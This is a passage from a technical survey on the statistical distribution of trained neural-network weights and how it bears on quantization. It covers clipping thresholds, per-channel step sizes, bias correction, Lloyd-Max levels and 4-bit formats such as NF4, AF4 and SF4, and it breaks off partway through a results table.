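Heavy tails might also arise because some filters detect small features. Such a filter needs large weights where the feature lies and weights near zero elsewhere. If a share p of the weights is Gaussian and the rest are negligible, the kurtosis is 3/p, so a filter with a third of its weights active would have a kurtosis of 9. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that small features could explain the heavy tails in the early layers of their ResNet20. They expect features to cover a larger area in deeper layers, which would explain why the tails get lighter there.

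Their own measurements only partly support this conjecture. The correlations between neighbouring weights are consistent with large weights sitting together, but they grew stronger with depth while the tails grew lighter. Their experiments with Bayesian networks, which average predictions over many plausible sets of weights, provide better support. In fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors mostly gave lower test error than Gaussian ones, so heavy tails seem to suit the task and may not be just a by-product of SGD. In ResNets, Gaussian priors with spatial correlations worked better than uncorrelated ones.

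### Sparse weights plus Gaussian noise

For large models, Si, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, propose that trained weights are the sum of two parts:

W = W* + Gaussian noise with variance σ²/n

W* is an ideal weight matrix with only a few nonzero entries, and n is the number of training examples. The noise would produce the bell-shaped distribution, and the nonzero entries of W* would produce the outliers. The noise term comes from a statistical theorem about estimates based on many examples, but the theorem requires a well-defined optimum. A neural network has many equivalent optima, since swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the output unchanged. The theorem also describes how an estimate varies between datasets, not directly how weights are spread within a matrix. The sparsity of W* is explicitly a hypothesis.

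Their evidence for a bell shape is an average kurtosis close to 3 in nine language, vision and multimodal models. They calculated it after discarding weights more than three standard deviations from the mean, which would lower an exact Gaussian's kurtosis from 3 to 2.83. LLaVA-NeXT matches that figure, while the other eight models range from 3.02 to 3.33. Those eight also have between 0.5% and 0.8% of their weights beyond three standard deviations, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. Here too, a Gaussian describes the bulk of the weights reasonably well but not the extremes. A few matrices had quite different shapes, such as an inverted T.

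Si and colleagues also tested whether Gaussian weights would be enough. They filled the language model DeBERTaV3-base with random Gaussian matrices and trained only the standard deviation of each. The model averaged 45 points on a set of language tests, compared with 88 after ordinary fine-tuning. This failure led them to add the sparse part to their account.

### First, last, depthwise and pruned layers

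Some layers are poor candidates for a standard curve, such as the skewed first and last layers of Jonkus's ResNet18. It is better to fit the first and last layers each on their own. The first layer works directly on the input, which can leave some of its weights untrained. In MNIST, for example, some pixels near the edge are black in every picture. If black has the value zero, a weight attached to such a pixel never receives a gradient. It keeps its starting value, or shrinks towards zero under weight decay, so the layer's histogram mixes trained and untrained weights. The last layer outputs the class scores and usually has no batch normalization to fold.

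Depthwise layers, common in networks for phones, apply each filter to a single input map, so a channel with a 3-by-3 window has nine weights instead of several hundred. Nine weights are too few to form a clear bell curve, and the distribution of the layer's pooled weights depends heavily on how much folding stretches each channel. Under PyTorch's uniform scheme, these weights also start out eight times as widely spread as those of a 576-weight channel. Direct measurements of their distribution are scarce, but there is indirect evidence that such networks are sensitive to quantization. *Robust Quantization* (Shkolnik, Chmiel and colleagues, 2020) reports that MobileNet-V2, which relies on depthwise layers, lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy when its weights were reduced to 4 bits, compared with 7.1 for ResNet-18 and 4.3 for ResNet-50. MobileNet-V2 is also much smaller than the other two,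 so depthwise layers may not be the only reason.

Magnitude pruning sets all weights below some magnitude to zero, leaving a spike at zero, an empty gap on either side and two separate tails. Pruning 80% of a layer whose weights follow a Laplace distribution creates a gap that extends to 1.14 standard deviations on either side of zero and raises the kurtosis from 6 to 9.6. The surviving weights have a kurtosis of 1.9, close to that of a uniform distribution, although none of them is near zero. Further training can move some survivors into the gap. A sensible model for a pruned layer treats the share of zeros and the distribution of the survivors separately.

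### Training towards a uniform distribution

Engineers can also choose the shape. Shkolnik and colleagues introduced kurtosis regularization (KURE), which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

loss = task loss + λ · average over layers of (kurtosis − 1.8)²

The target of 1.8 is the kurtosis of a uniform distribution. Uniformly distributed weights suit a uniform quantizer because they use all its allowed values about equally and have no tails to clip. They argue that errors in the quantizer's step size also matter less for uniform weights than for Gaussian ones. Their proof has a sign error, but the conclusion still holds at 4 bits after the error is corrected. For equal small changes in step size around the optimum, the mean squared error rises about three times as fast for a Gaussian of unit variance as for a uniform distribution.

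They fine-tuned pretrained ImageNet classifiers with the penalty, then quantized the weights but left the activations in floating point. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Network | Method | Unquantized | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | 2-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1 | 71.8 | 62.9 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50 | KURE | 76.3 | 75.6 | 73.6 | 64.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 69.7 | 62.6 | 52.4 | 0.5 |
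| ResNet-18 | KURE | 70.3 | 68.3 | 62.6 | 40.2 |
| MobileNet-V2 | Standard | 71.8 | 60.4 | 31.8 | – |
| MobileNet-V2 | KURE | 71.3 | 67.6 | 56.6 | – |

The penalty barely affects the unquantized accuracy, so these networks can work without bell-shaped weights. This is evidence against any theory that good weights must be Gaussian.

A kurtosis of 1.8 doesn't guarantee a uniform distribution. *Quantization Aware Training, ERNIE and Kurtosis Regularizer* (2021) calls kurtosis a proxy, though a useful one, because different distributions can have the same kurtosis. For example, a layer with four ninths of its weights at zero and the rest split equally between +1 and −1 also has a kurtosis of exactly 1.8.

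*R2 Loss* (2023), which presents a competing method, makes another criticism. It reports that weights trained with KURE still span a wider range than weights trained with its own method, and so need a larger step size. This is plausible because a single outlier can widen the range while adding little to KURE's penalty. In a uniform layer of 73,728 weights, one weight at ten standard deviations raises the kurtosis only from 1.8 to about 1.93, but under min-max quantization it makes the step size almost six times as large.

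*KurTail* (2025) applies the kurtosis objective to language models by searching for rotations that make the signals between layers more uniform, instead of retraining the weights towards that shape.

### Training towards clusters

In *Soft Quantization*, Bernstein, Di Carlo and Schwab (2026) fine-tune a trained network with an attraction between nearby weights. The attraction acts only between weights in the same layer that differ by less than a range r, and each such pair adds a term proportional to |difference| − r to the loss. The term is lowest when the two weights are equal. The range is a fixed multiple of the layer's standard deviation. Weights gather into clusters within a few passes through the data, and most clusters then collapse to a single value. Layers can end up with different numbers of clusters, and a layer with K distinct values needs log₂ K bits per weight if every code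 has the same length.

On a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, some settings gave higher accuracy with fewer bits per weight than 4-bit histogram-equalized quantization, which places the allowed values according to how many weights lie in each part of the range. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline isn't state of the art, and they tested only one small network. They found that the clustered weights lay 50% farther from the original weights than the baseline's weights did, but the loss rose much less than it did after random changes of the same size. The attraction therefore seems to move weights in directions that have little effect on the loss.

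A smooth curve is the wrong model for a layer whose weights are clustered at a few shared values. Binarized training leaves only two values, so the weights depart even further from a bell shape. Clustering moves most weights only a short distance, so the variance and kurtosis may hardly change, and a histogram with wide bins may still look like a bell. Counting the distinct values in the layer reveals the clusters.

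## Choosing a step size and clipping threshold

When a layer's weights form a smooth bell-shaped histogram rather than separate clusters, the fitted density is enough to predict how much error a uniform quantizer will add. Once the number of bits is fixed, the engineer only has to choose the clipping threshold. Raising it clips fewer of the large weights but increases the step size, which rounds the many small weights more coarsely.

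### Rounding error and clipping error

Let T be the clipping threshold, which is also the largest allowed value. A code of m bits can take 2ᵐ values. Spreading these evenly from −T to T gives the step size:

Δ = 2T / (2ᵐ − 1)

Weights inside the range suffer only rounding error, which lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If the density is nearly flat across a single step, all errors in that interval are equally likely, and their mean square is Δ²/12. Weights outside the range lose whatever part of them exceeds T. For a symmetric density f, the total mean squared error is therefore about:

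D(T) = Δ²/12 + 2 ∫ (x − T)² f(x) dx

The integral runs from T to infinity. The sum slightly overstates the error, because it charges rounding error to the clipped weights as well.

Raising T increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

T / (3(2ᵐ − 1)²) = 2 ∫ (x − T) f(x) dx

The right-hand side is the average amount that clipping removes from a weight's magnitude, taken over all weights. Each extra bit makes the left-hand side roughly four times smaller, so the best threshold increases with the number of bits. For Gaussian weights, it is about 2.5 standard deviations at 4 bits, which clips 1.2% of the weights, and about 3.9 at 8 bits, which clips one in 11,000.

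Lin and colleagues took their step sizes from a textbook table of optimal values. The table below lists some of these values for weights with a standard deviation of 1, along with the resulting signal-to-quantization-noise ratio (SQNR). The SQNR is the mean squared weight divided by the mean squared error, expressed in decibels, so 10 dB is a factor of ten and 3 dB is about a factor of two.

| Bits | Gaussian step size | Gaussian SQNR | Laplace step size | Laplace SQNR |
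|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 9.3 dB | 1.087 | 7.1 dB |
| 3 | 0.586 | 14.3 dB | 0.731 | 11.4 dB |
| 4 | 0.335 | 19.4 dB | 0.456 | 16.0 dB |

The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than the Gaussian, so it needs larger steps and still leaves more error. Choosing the wrong distribution increases the error moderately. At 4 bits, using the Gaussian step on Laplace weights loses about 1.8 dB, as does using the Laplace step on Gaussian weights.

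### A Gaussian layer at 4 bits

Suppose a layer has Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best 4-bit step size is 0.335 × 0.02 = 0.0067, and the 16 allowed values run from −0.05025 to 0.05025. Rounding contributes 0.0067²/12 = 3.74 × 10⁻⁶ to the mean squared error, and clipping contributes 0.92 × 10⁻⁶. Without the rounding error wrongly charged to clipped weights, the total is 4.62 × 10⁻⁶. The mean squared weight is 0.02² = 4 × 10⁻⁴, so:

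SQNR = 10 log₁₀(4 × 10⁻⁴ / 4.62 × 10⁻⁶) = 19.4 dB

Now suppose the largest weight lies at six standard deviations, or 0.12. Min-max quantization widens the range to include it, so the step size becomes 0.24/15 = 0.016. No weights are clipped, but the rounding error rises to 0.016²/12 = 2.13 × 10⁻⁵ and the SQNR falls to 12.7 dB. About 98% of the weights are rounded to just six of the 16 allowed values. A fifth bit for every weight would raise the SQNR of min-max quantization to only 19.0 dB. In a layer of 73,728 weights, clipping the single outlier to 0.05025 would instead add about 1% to the mean squared error.

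A weight six standard deviations from the mean is very unlikely under a Gaussian. If all 73,728 weights were Gaussian, the largest in magnitude would typically lie near 4.35 standard deviations, and min-max quantization would reach 15.5 dB. Clipping therefore lowers the squared error even without outliers.

The 16 values in this example are ±0.00335, ±0.01005 and so on, without zero. The usual signed codes from −8 to 7 include zero, which shifts the whole set by half a step. On Gaussian weights, this shift causes a loss of about 0.1 dB.

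Aktukmak, Huang and Ding (2026) argue in *StatQAT* that min-max quantization minimizes the squared error only for uniformly distributed weights. It isn't quite optimal even for those, because with 16 allowed values, placing the outermost ones half a step inside the range instead of at its ends cuts the squared error by 12%.

### Thresholds from a formula and from a search

Analytical clipping for integer quantization (ACIQ) turns this calculation into a recipe: estimate the width of the density and multiply it by a constant worked out in advance. Banner, Nahshan and colleagues (2018), in *Post training 4-bit quantization of convolution networks for rapid-deployment*, derived the constants. Their T lies half a step beyond the largest allowed value, so Δ = 2T/2ᵐ. For a Laplace density of width b, the error is:

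D(T) = T² / (3 · 4ᵐ) + 2b² · exp(−T/b)

Setting its derivative to zero gives T / (3 · 4ᵐ) = b · exp(−T/b), which has to be solved numerically. The solutions are 2.83b for 2 bits, 3.89b for 3 bits and 5.03b for 4 bits. Since b is the standard deviation divided by √2, the 4-bit threshold is 3.56 standard deviations and the step size is 0.445. Lin and colleagues give a step size of 0.456 because they treat the outermost values differently.

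Banner and colleagues checked the formula on 10,000 simulated Laplace values. It agreed well with the measured error except when they combined very few bits with a large threshold, where the density isn't flat across a step. The formula is also fast, whereas an older method that searches for the threshold with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence took them 48 hours on ResNet-50.

The ACIQ paper applies its method to activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next. With 4-bit activations and 8-bit weights, ACIQ raised ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 61.5% to 66.6% and ResNet-101's from 66.5% to 72.6%. The paper doesn't use ACIQ for weights because it reports no advantage in clipping them. These gains are therefore not evidence that the same method improves stored weights.

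Aktukmak and colleagues did apply a Gaussian threshold to weights, during quantization-aware training, which simulates quantization so that the network can adapt to it. They compared it with a method that assumes no density. That method gives each weight w the nearest code k, then recomputes the step size by least squares and repeats:

Δ = Σ w·k / Σ k²

This formula applies to codes without an offset. On a 4-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the Gaussian threshold and the repeated fit gave test losses of 0.0057 and 0.0058, compared with 0.0063 for min-max quantization and 0.0050 without quantization. On the language model Llama 3 8B, with 4-bit weights and a step size for each channel, the repeated fit averaged 60.2% on eight reasoning tests and the Gaussian threshold averaged 36.7%, compared with 60.8% without quantization.

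That failure is surprising because Lifar and colleagues found that a Gaussian closely fits most matrices of a Llama-3-8B model. A plausible explanation is that a Gaussian threshold severely clips the few extreme weights, which barely affect the researchers' measure of fit.

### One step size per channel

After folding, channels in the same layer can differ greatly in width. If they share a step size under min-max quantization, a channel four times narrower than the widest one gets a step four times too large. This lowers its SQNR by 12 dB, equivalent to losing two bits. The folding factors of 2 and 0.5 from the earlier example would create this fourfold difference between two channels that started out equally wide.

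Giving each output channel its own step size solves the problem with little overhead. A layer with 73,728 weights in 128 channels needs 128 step sizes instead of one, and the hardware still rescales each output only once. Separate step sizes for the channels of the incoming activations would be much harder to implement efficiently, because every term in a sum could then need a different factor.

Jonkus compared using one step size per layer with using one per channel on ResNet18 at 8 bits. Per-channel step sizes cut the mean absolute error of min-max quantization from 0.00243 to 0.000795. With clipping thresholds fitted to the weights, the error fell only from 0.000764 to 0.000693. Much of the benefit of clipping with a shared step size therefore came from compensating for differences in weight range between channels, which per-channel step sizes handle without clipping any weights.

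### Adding errors across layers

Quantizing a whole network introduces errors at many points, and Lin and colleagues worked out how they combine. Consider a weight w with error e, multiplied by an activation a with error d:

(w + e)(a + d) ≈ wa + wd + ae

The approximation drops ed, the product of two small errors. Suppose that the errors average zero and that all four quantities are independent. The mean square of wd, divided by that of wa, is then the inverse of the activation's SQNR. The mean square of ae, divided in the same way, is the inverse of the weight's SQNR. Writing γ for an SQNR as a plain ratio, not in decibels:

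1/γ(product) = 1/γ(weight) + 1/γ(activation)

A layer sums many such products. If they are independent, their sum has the same signal-to-error ratio as each product, so the same rule applies across layers. At the network's output, 1/γ is the sum of the inverse SQNRs of all the quantization steps before it.

An SQNR of 19.4 dB is a ratio of 87. If a ten-layer network quantizes the weights and activations of every layer at this SQNR, there are 20 quantization steps, and the output ratio is 87/20 = 4.35, or 6.4 dB. Doubling the depth lowers the output SQNR by another 3 dB. The output SQNR cannot exceed that of the worst single step, so one badly quantized layer can degrade the output even if the others are quantized well.

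### Dividing the bits

The addition rule also shows how to divide bits among layers. Lin and colleagues assumed that each bit adds κ decibels of SQNR, so a layer with ratio γᵢ needs 10 log₁₀(γᵢ)/κ bits per weight. Let ρᵢ be the number of weights in the layer and λᵢ = 1/γᵢ its contribution to the output error. Making the model as small as possible for a given total error means minimizing:

−Σ ρᵢ log λᵢ, with Σ λᵢ fixed

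At the minimum, ρᵢ/λᵢ is the same for every layer. Each layer's share of the error is therefore proportional to its number of weights, and the bit widths of two layers differ by:

bitsᵢ − bitsⱼ = 10 log₁₀(ρⱼ/ρᵢ) / κ

With κ = 3, a layer with twice as many weights as another gets one bit fewer per weight. In their CIFAR-10 network, the first layer had 7,000 weights and the last convolutional layer had 1.6 million, so the last convolutional layer got eight bits fewer per weight than the first.

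For models below about 25 million bits, this division cut the size of the convolutional layers by more than 20% at the same error rate. On a larger network for ImageNet, it saved at most a million bits, less than 1% of the model, because most of the weights were in fully connected layers, which the scheme did not cover. Lin and colleagues also reported a record error of 6.78% on CIFAR-10, but this is not evidence for their weight quantizer, because the network had 8-bit activations but floating-point weights and they had trained it further after quantization.

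The value of κ is also doubtful. Lin and colleagues cite about 5 dB per bit for ideal Gaussian data but measured only 2 to 4 dB per bit in their network. Part of the shortfall may be because they tripled the standard deviation, which lowers the SQNR of a Gaussian layer at 4 bits from 19.4 dB to 10.7 dB (2.7 dB per bit).

In one network, the SQNR predicted by the addition rule was within 3 dB of the measured value at every layer. In another, the measured SQNR was higher than predicted at every layer, by up to 5.7 dB, so the errors accumulated more slowly than the rule predicts.

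Errors from different layers of a trained network can partly cancel. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained language model, Qwen3-32B, with a randomly initialized copy. Rounding the weights to a 4-bit format caused nearly the same relative weight error in both, but the final error in the signals between layers was 5.5 times as large in the random copy. In that copy, each layer's new error was almost unrelated to the error from earlier layers, as the addition rule assumes. In the trained model, the new error tended to oppose the earlier error, which cancelled half of the added squared error over the first 48 of 64 layers. Removing the opposing component in 32 of the layers almost tripled the final relative error.

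Banner and colleagues divided bits among the channels of a single layer by minimizing the sum of T²/(3 · 4ᵐ) over the channels, with the total number of allowed values fixed. The best number of allowed values for a channel is then proportional to T^(2/3), so a channel with eight times the T gets four times as many values, or two more bits. With 4-bit weights on average and 8-bit activations, this allocation raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 59.7% to 66.7%.

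### When lower weight error means lower accuracy

All of these calculations aim for a small weight error. Jonkus tested whether a small error preserves accuracy, using thresholds computed from the best-fitting density of each ResNet18 layer or channel. The thesis calls this method ACIQ, but the method minimizes the mean absolute error instead of the mean squared error. The absolute rounding error averages Δ/4, so the best threshold clips a fixed share of the weights, one in 2^(m+1).

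The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent, with activations left in floating point. The unquantized network scores 69.86%.

| Bits | One step size per | Min-max accuracy | Fitted-clipping accuracy | Min-max weight error | Fitted-clipping weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | layer | 69.62 | 65.31 | 0.00243 | 0.00076 |
| 8 | channel | 69.71 | 67.56 | 0.00080 | 0.00069 |
| 4 | layer | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.0394 | 0.0070 |
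| 4 | channel | 44.5 | 2.1 | 0.0144 | 0.0068 |

Fitted clipping had lower weight error than min-max quantization in every row of the table. It also had lower accuracy, except at 4 bits with one step size per layer, where both methods left the network unusable. At 4 bits with one step size per channel, fitted clipping more than halved the weight error but left the classifier almost useless. The pattern was milder in the 500 small MNIST networks. At the same setting, fitted clipping reduced their average weight error from 0.0103 to 0.0077, but their average accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 94.5% for min-max quantization.

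The choice of absolute error probably explains part of this. At 8 bits, minimizing absolute error clips one weight in 512, whereas minimizing squared error clips one in 11,000 if the weights are Gaussian. In one late layer of ResNet18, the largest weight was 1.144 and the fitted threshold was 0.203, so clipping removed more than four fifths of that weight. This loss equals the rounding error of about 2,400 average weights when measured by absolute error, but about 4.2 million when measured by squared error, which is more weights than the layer contains. Jonkus chose absolute error because squared error is sensitive to outliers, but that sensitivity may be useful if large weights matter to the network.

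Choosing the clipping threshold to minimize squared error has had better results, although the evidence is inconclusive. In *Quantization Range Estimation for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for the threshold that gave the smallest squared error in each layer. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 4-bit weights and activations, their full method reached 94.67%, compared with 89.09% for min-max quantization and 95.15% without quantization. The full method also takes square roots of the weight magnitudes before quantizing, which makes the allowed values unequally spaced, so the gain can't all be attributed to the threshold. On Inception-v3, the full method reached only 89.4%, below two of the four other methods compared.

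The search narrows an interval of thresholds, assuming that the error has a single minimum. The proof of this holds the codes constant while the threshold changes, so it establishes convexity only between the points where a code changes. Trying a grid of thresholds first would guard against stopping at a minimum that isn't the lowest.

### Shifted output means and bias correction

Jonkus proposes that clipping hurts accuracy by shifting the average output of each channel. If quantization changes the weights of a channel by ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the error in its output for inputs x₁, x₂ and so on is:

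Σ εⱼxⱼ = Σ εⱼ·E[xⱼ] + Σ εⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

E[xⱼ] is the average input. The first sum on the right is the same for every image, and the second varies. Many convolutional networks replace negative activations with zero, so the average inputs to the next layer are positive and errors of the same sign add up. Clipping causes such errors when one tail is heavier than the other. If a channel's largest weights are mostly positive, clipping them makes most of the large errors negative. The addition rule omits this effect because it assumes that errors average zero.

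Bias correction removes the constant part by subtracting it from the channel's bias:

new bias = old bias − Σ εⱼ·E[xⱼ]

Bias correction can use average inputs measured on sample images or, without any data, calculated from the preceding batch normalization. If the normalization's outputs are Gaussian with mean β and standard deviation γ, replacing the negative ones with zero gives an average of γ·φ(β/γ) + β·Φ(β/γ), where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Jonkus cites an extreme case in which bias correction alone raised the accuracy of an 8-bit MobileNetV2 from 0.12% to 52.02%.

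In ResNet18 it repaired only part of the damage. The figures are again percentages for one step size per channel.

| Bits | Method | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Min-max | 69.71 | 69.76 |
| 8 | Fitted clipping | 67.56 | 68.57 |
| 4 | Min-max | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| 4 | Fitted clipping | 2.1 | 14.6 |

At 4 bits, the correction recovered half of the accuracy lost to min-max quantization but less than a fifth of the accuracy lost to fitted clipping. The correction is a constant, so it cannot remove the part of the error that varies between images. Clipping a large weight causes this kind of error because it weakens the channel's response to whatever feature that weight detects.

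The direct evidence that shifted means make clipping fail is also mixed. At 8 bits, the mean shift in ResNet18's final activations was 0.079 with fitted clipping and 0.0085 with min-max quantization, which supports the explanation. Across the 500 MNIST networks at 4 bits, total shift correlated with accuracy loss, with rank correlations of 0.76 for fitted clipping and 0.71 for min-max quantization. But fitted clipping produced smaller shifts than min-max quantization in every block of those networks and still gave no better accuracy. In ResNet18, the correction raised the final shift under fitted clipping from 0.079 to 0.088, yet accuracy improved. Shifted means clearly reduce accuracy, but they can't be the whole reason clipping fails.

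Banner and colleagues used a simpler correction that needs no information about activations. It makes the mean of each channel's quantized weights equal the original mean. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 59.7% to 67.4% and that of Inception-v3 from 38.4% to 59.5%.

### Minimizing the output error

A more direct approach is to choose the codes that change a layer's output least. The mean squared output error of one channel is:

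Σᵢ Σⱼ εᵢεⱼ · E[xᵢxⱼ]

The mean squared output error is proportional to the squared weight error only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have zero mean and equal variance. Real inputs rarely satisfy these conditions. Suppose two inputs always have the same value x, both weights are 0.4, and the step size is 1. Ordinary rounding turns both weights into 0, which changes the output by 0.8x. Rounding one weight to 0 and the other to 1 changes it by only 0.2x. The second choice has a larger squared weight error (0.52 instead of 0.32), but its squared output error is 16 times smaller.

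GPTQ, a widely used method for language models, finds such combinations by rounding weights in sequence and adjusting the remaining ones to compensate. In the example, it would round the first 0.4 to 0, raise the second weight to 0.8 and round that to 1. *Revisiting Error Feedback for Model Quantization* (2026) describes this family of methods as using the covariance of a layer's inputs to adjust weights before quantizing them. These methods need sample inputs. A histogram of weights can't replace them because two layers with identical weight distributions may have very different inputs.

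The rounding formula remains useful in these methods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BAQ*, multiply Δ²/12 by an estimate of how strongly an error in each weight affects the layer's output. Call the resulting loss c/4ᴿ for a weight stored in R bits. For a fixed total number of bits, the best choice is:

R = average bits + ½ log₂(c / geometric mean of all c)

A weight with 16 times the usual c gets two extra bits, and every weight has the same expected loss. Lin and colleagues' rule also divides the error equally among weights, but it has no term for sensitivity. In practice, all weights in a column of the matrix share one bit width, which adds only about 0.004 bits of overhead per weight. On OPT language models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, quantized to 2 bits, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was up to 56 times lower than with GPTQ, which often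 degrades badly at 2 bits. *RaanA* (2025) instead divides bits among layers according to the error each would cause in the whole model's output.

Compensating for errors within one layer does not correct those that arrive from earlier layers. *Qronos* (Zhang, Colbert and colleagues, 2025) corrects both. On recent Llama and Qwen language models at 4 bits or fewer, it consistently outperformed earlier methods that adapt the rounding to the data.

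Similar ideas help image classifiers at very low precision. *Efficient Tuning Before Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization for Stochastic Gradient Descent-optimized Models* (2026) adjusts the network before quantizing it. For ResNet-18 with 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations, this reduced the squared error of layer outputs by 35.2% on average, though by less in the final layers. *Cat* (2025) extends the idea behind bias correction to the network's final scores. It clusters similar outputs and gives each cluster its own scale and shift. This improved the accuracy of MNasX2, a compact classifier, by about 1% with 2-bit weights and activations.

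## Choosing unequal levels and variable-length codes

A uniform quantizer spaces its allowed values, or levels, equally, although weights are common near zero and rare in the tails. Engineers can exploit this mismatch by placing the levels closer together near zero, or by keeping the uniform grid and storing common codes in fewer bits than rare ones. The second method gets closer to the theoretical limit, but the processor has to unpack codes of varying length.

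### The Lloyd-Max algorithm

The levels that minimize squared error satisfy two conditions. Each weight is assigned to its nearest level, so the boundaries lie midway between neighbouring levels. Each level is the mean of the weights assigned to it, because the mean minimizes their squared error. The Lloyd-Max algorithm applies the two conditions in turn until the levels stop changing.

For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and four levels starting at ±0.5 and ±1.5, the boundaries are at 0 and ±1. The weights between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.460, and those above 1 have a mean of 1.525, so the levels move to ±0.460 and ±1.525. The outer boundaries shift to ±0.992, which changes the means to 0.457 and 1.519. Repeating these steps converges to levels of ±0.453 and ±1.510.

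Neither step can increase the error, but on a real layer the algorithm can stop at a local minimum, so it is worth trying several starting points. The table gives the best possible SQNR in decibels with equal and unequal spacing.

| Bits | Gaussian, equal | Gaussian, unequal | Laplace, equal | Laplace, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
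| 4 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 16.0 | 18.1 |

Unequal levels help more when the weight distribution has heavier tails. At 4 bits, they gain 0.8 dB over equal levels for Gaussian weights, equivalent to about a seventh of a bit, and 2.2 dB for Laplace weights, equivalent to more than a third of a bit.

### The cube-root rule

With many levels, a formula can replace the iteration. Let g(x) be the share of the N levels per unit of x, so that neighbouring levels near x are 1/(N·g(x)) apart. The rounding error there is the squared spacing divided by 12, and averaging over the weight density f gives:

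D = 1/(12N²) · ∫ f(x) / g(x)² dx

The shares must add up to 1. Under that constraint, the error is smallest when f/g³ is the same everywhere, so g is proportional to the cube root of f. Substituting this back gives:

D = 1/(12N²) · (∫ f(x)^(1/3) dx)³

The cube root of a Gaussian density is another Gaussian curve, √3 times as wide, so the integral gives D = (π√3/2) · σ²/N², or about 2.72σ²/N². For a Laplace density the constant is 4.5. With 16 levels, the Gaussian formula gives an error of 0.0106σ², while the Lloyd-Max levels have an error of 0.0095σ², so the approximation is already usable at 4 bits.

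Under this rule, the levels are more spread out than the weights. Where weights are eight times rarer, the levels are still half as dense. Orr, Ribar and Luschi (2025), in *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation*, tested other exponents on simulated data and found that the cube root worked best and nearly matched Lloyd-Max. An exponent of 1, which uses all levels about equally often, did worse.

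They also found that the cube-root rule works poorly for Student's t distribution. When ν is 5, the cube root of the density is a Cauchy curve, whose tails are so heavy that the outermost of 16 levels can be nearly 18 standard deviations from zero. Lloyd-Max is safer for weights with this distribution.

### NF4 and the objections to it

Quantizers for language models commonly use block scaling, in which a short run of weights shares one scale. The quantizer divides the weights in a block by their largest magnitude, so that they all lie between −1 and 1, and rounds each to one of 16 fixed levels. It stores the scale alongside the codes. A 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 0.25 bits per weight.

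The best-known set of levels for this purpose is NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat), which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in *QLoRA* (2023), a method for fine-tuning quantized language models. They took eight evenly spaced probabilities from 0.032 to 0.5 and nine from 0.5 to 0.968, found the corresponding points of a Gaussian, and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. Both sets include 0.5, so zero is a level, and there is one more level above zero than below it. The gap between levels is 0.08 just above zero and 0.28 at the positive end.

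*NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)* (Yoshida, 2023) showed that NF4 does not place equal expected numbers of weights at each of its 16 levels. In the language model LLaMA-13B, each level received between 2% and 9% of the weights, whereas an equal split would give 6.25%. Dettmers and colleagues call NF4 information-theoretically optimal for Gaussian weights on the grounds that it splits them equally.

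No fixed set of levels can suit every block size. For Gaussian weights, the largest magnitude is typically 2.55 standard deviations in a block of 64 but 3.76 in a block of 4,096. Dividing by a larger maximum moves the other weights closer to zero. In a typical block of 4,096, the top two NF4 levels together receive only about 0.7% of the weights.

Using all quantization levels equally often is the wrong goal because it doesn't minimize rounding error. It only ensures that lossless compression can't shrink the codes further. Yoshida built codes that actually used all levels equally, and they performed worse than NF4 on language models.

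Yoshida's alternative, AF4, minimizes the expected absolute error for a given block size. Across five language models and two text collections, it gave lower perplexity than NF4 in eight of ten cases with blocks of 4,096. With NF4's default blocks of 64, it did so in only six, so there is little reason to switch at that size. Minimizing rounding error does not guarantee a good model. Yoshida first tried minimizing squared error, which gave worse models. AF4 also keeps −1, 0 and 1 as levels, although this raises the average error, because the models performed worse without them.

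*Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)* (2025) points out a further flaw in AF4, which minimizes the error of the scaled weights even though the network multiplies them by the scale again before using them. The same scaled error therefore becomes a larger weight error in a block with a larger maximum.

Orr and colleagues applied the cube-root rule to block-scaled weights and got about the same performance as NF4 on language models. They gained more by storing the sign of the largest weight with the scale. This takes one extra bit per block, but the largest weight then always scales to +1, which frees the level at −1 for other weights. The improvement was greatest at around 3 bits. NF4 is still widely used, and *Towards Green AI* (2026) describes it as the recommended 4-bit format in bitsandbytes, a popular quantization library.

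### Levels for heavier tails

In *Learning from Students*, Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the Gaussian in NF4's construction with a Student's t distribution. They fitted distributions to the weights and activations of 30 networks, found that Student's t usually fitted best, and chose ν = 5 degrees of freedom for their format, SF4. The average fitted ν was 2.7 for ResNet18's weights and 6.8 for Llama-2-7B's. On Llama-2-7B, average accuracy was 0.76% higher with SF4 than with NF4.

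Unlike most of these formats, SF4 also has results for convolutional networks. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent, with weights and activations both in 4 bits and one scale per channel. E2M1 is a 4-bit floating-point format with two exponent bits and one fraction bit, whose positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

| Format | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
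| Unquantized | 69.8 | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| Uniform | 40.1 | 29.4 | 47.5 |
| E2M1 | 55.4 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| NF4 | 58.0 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
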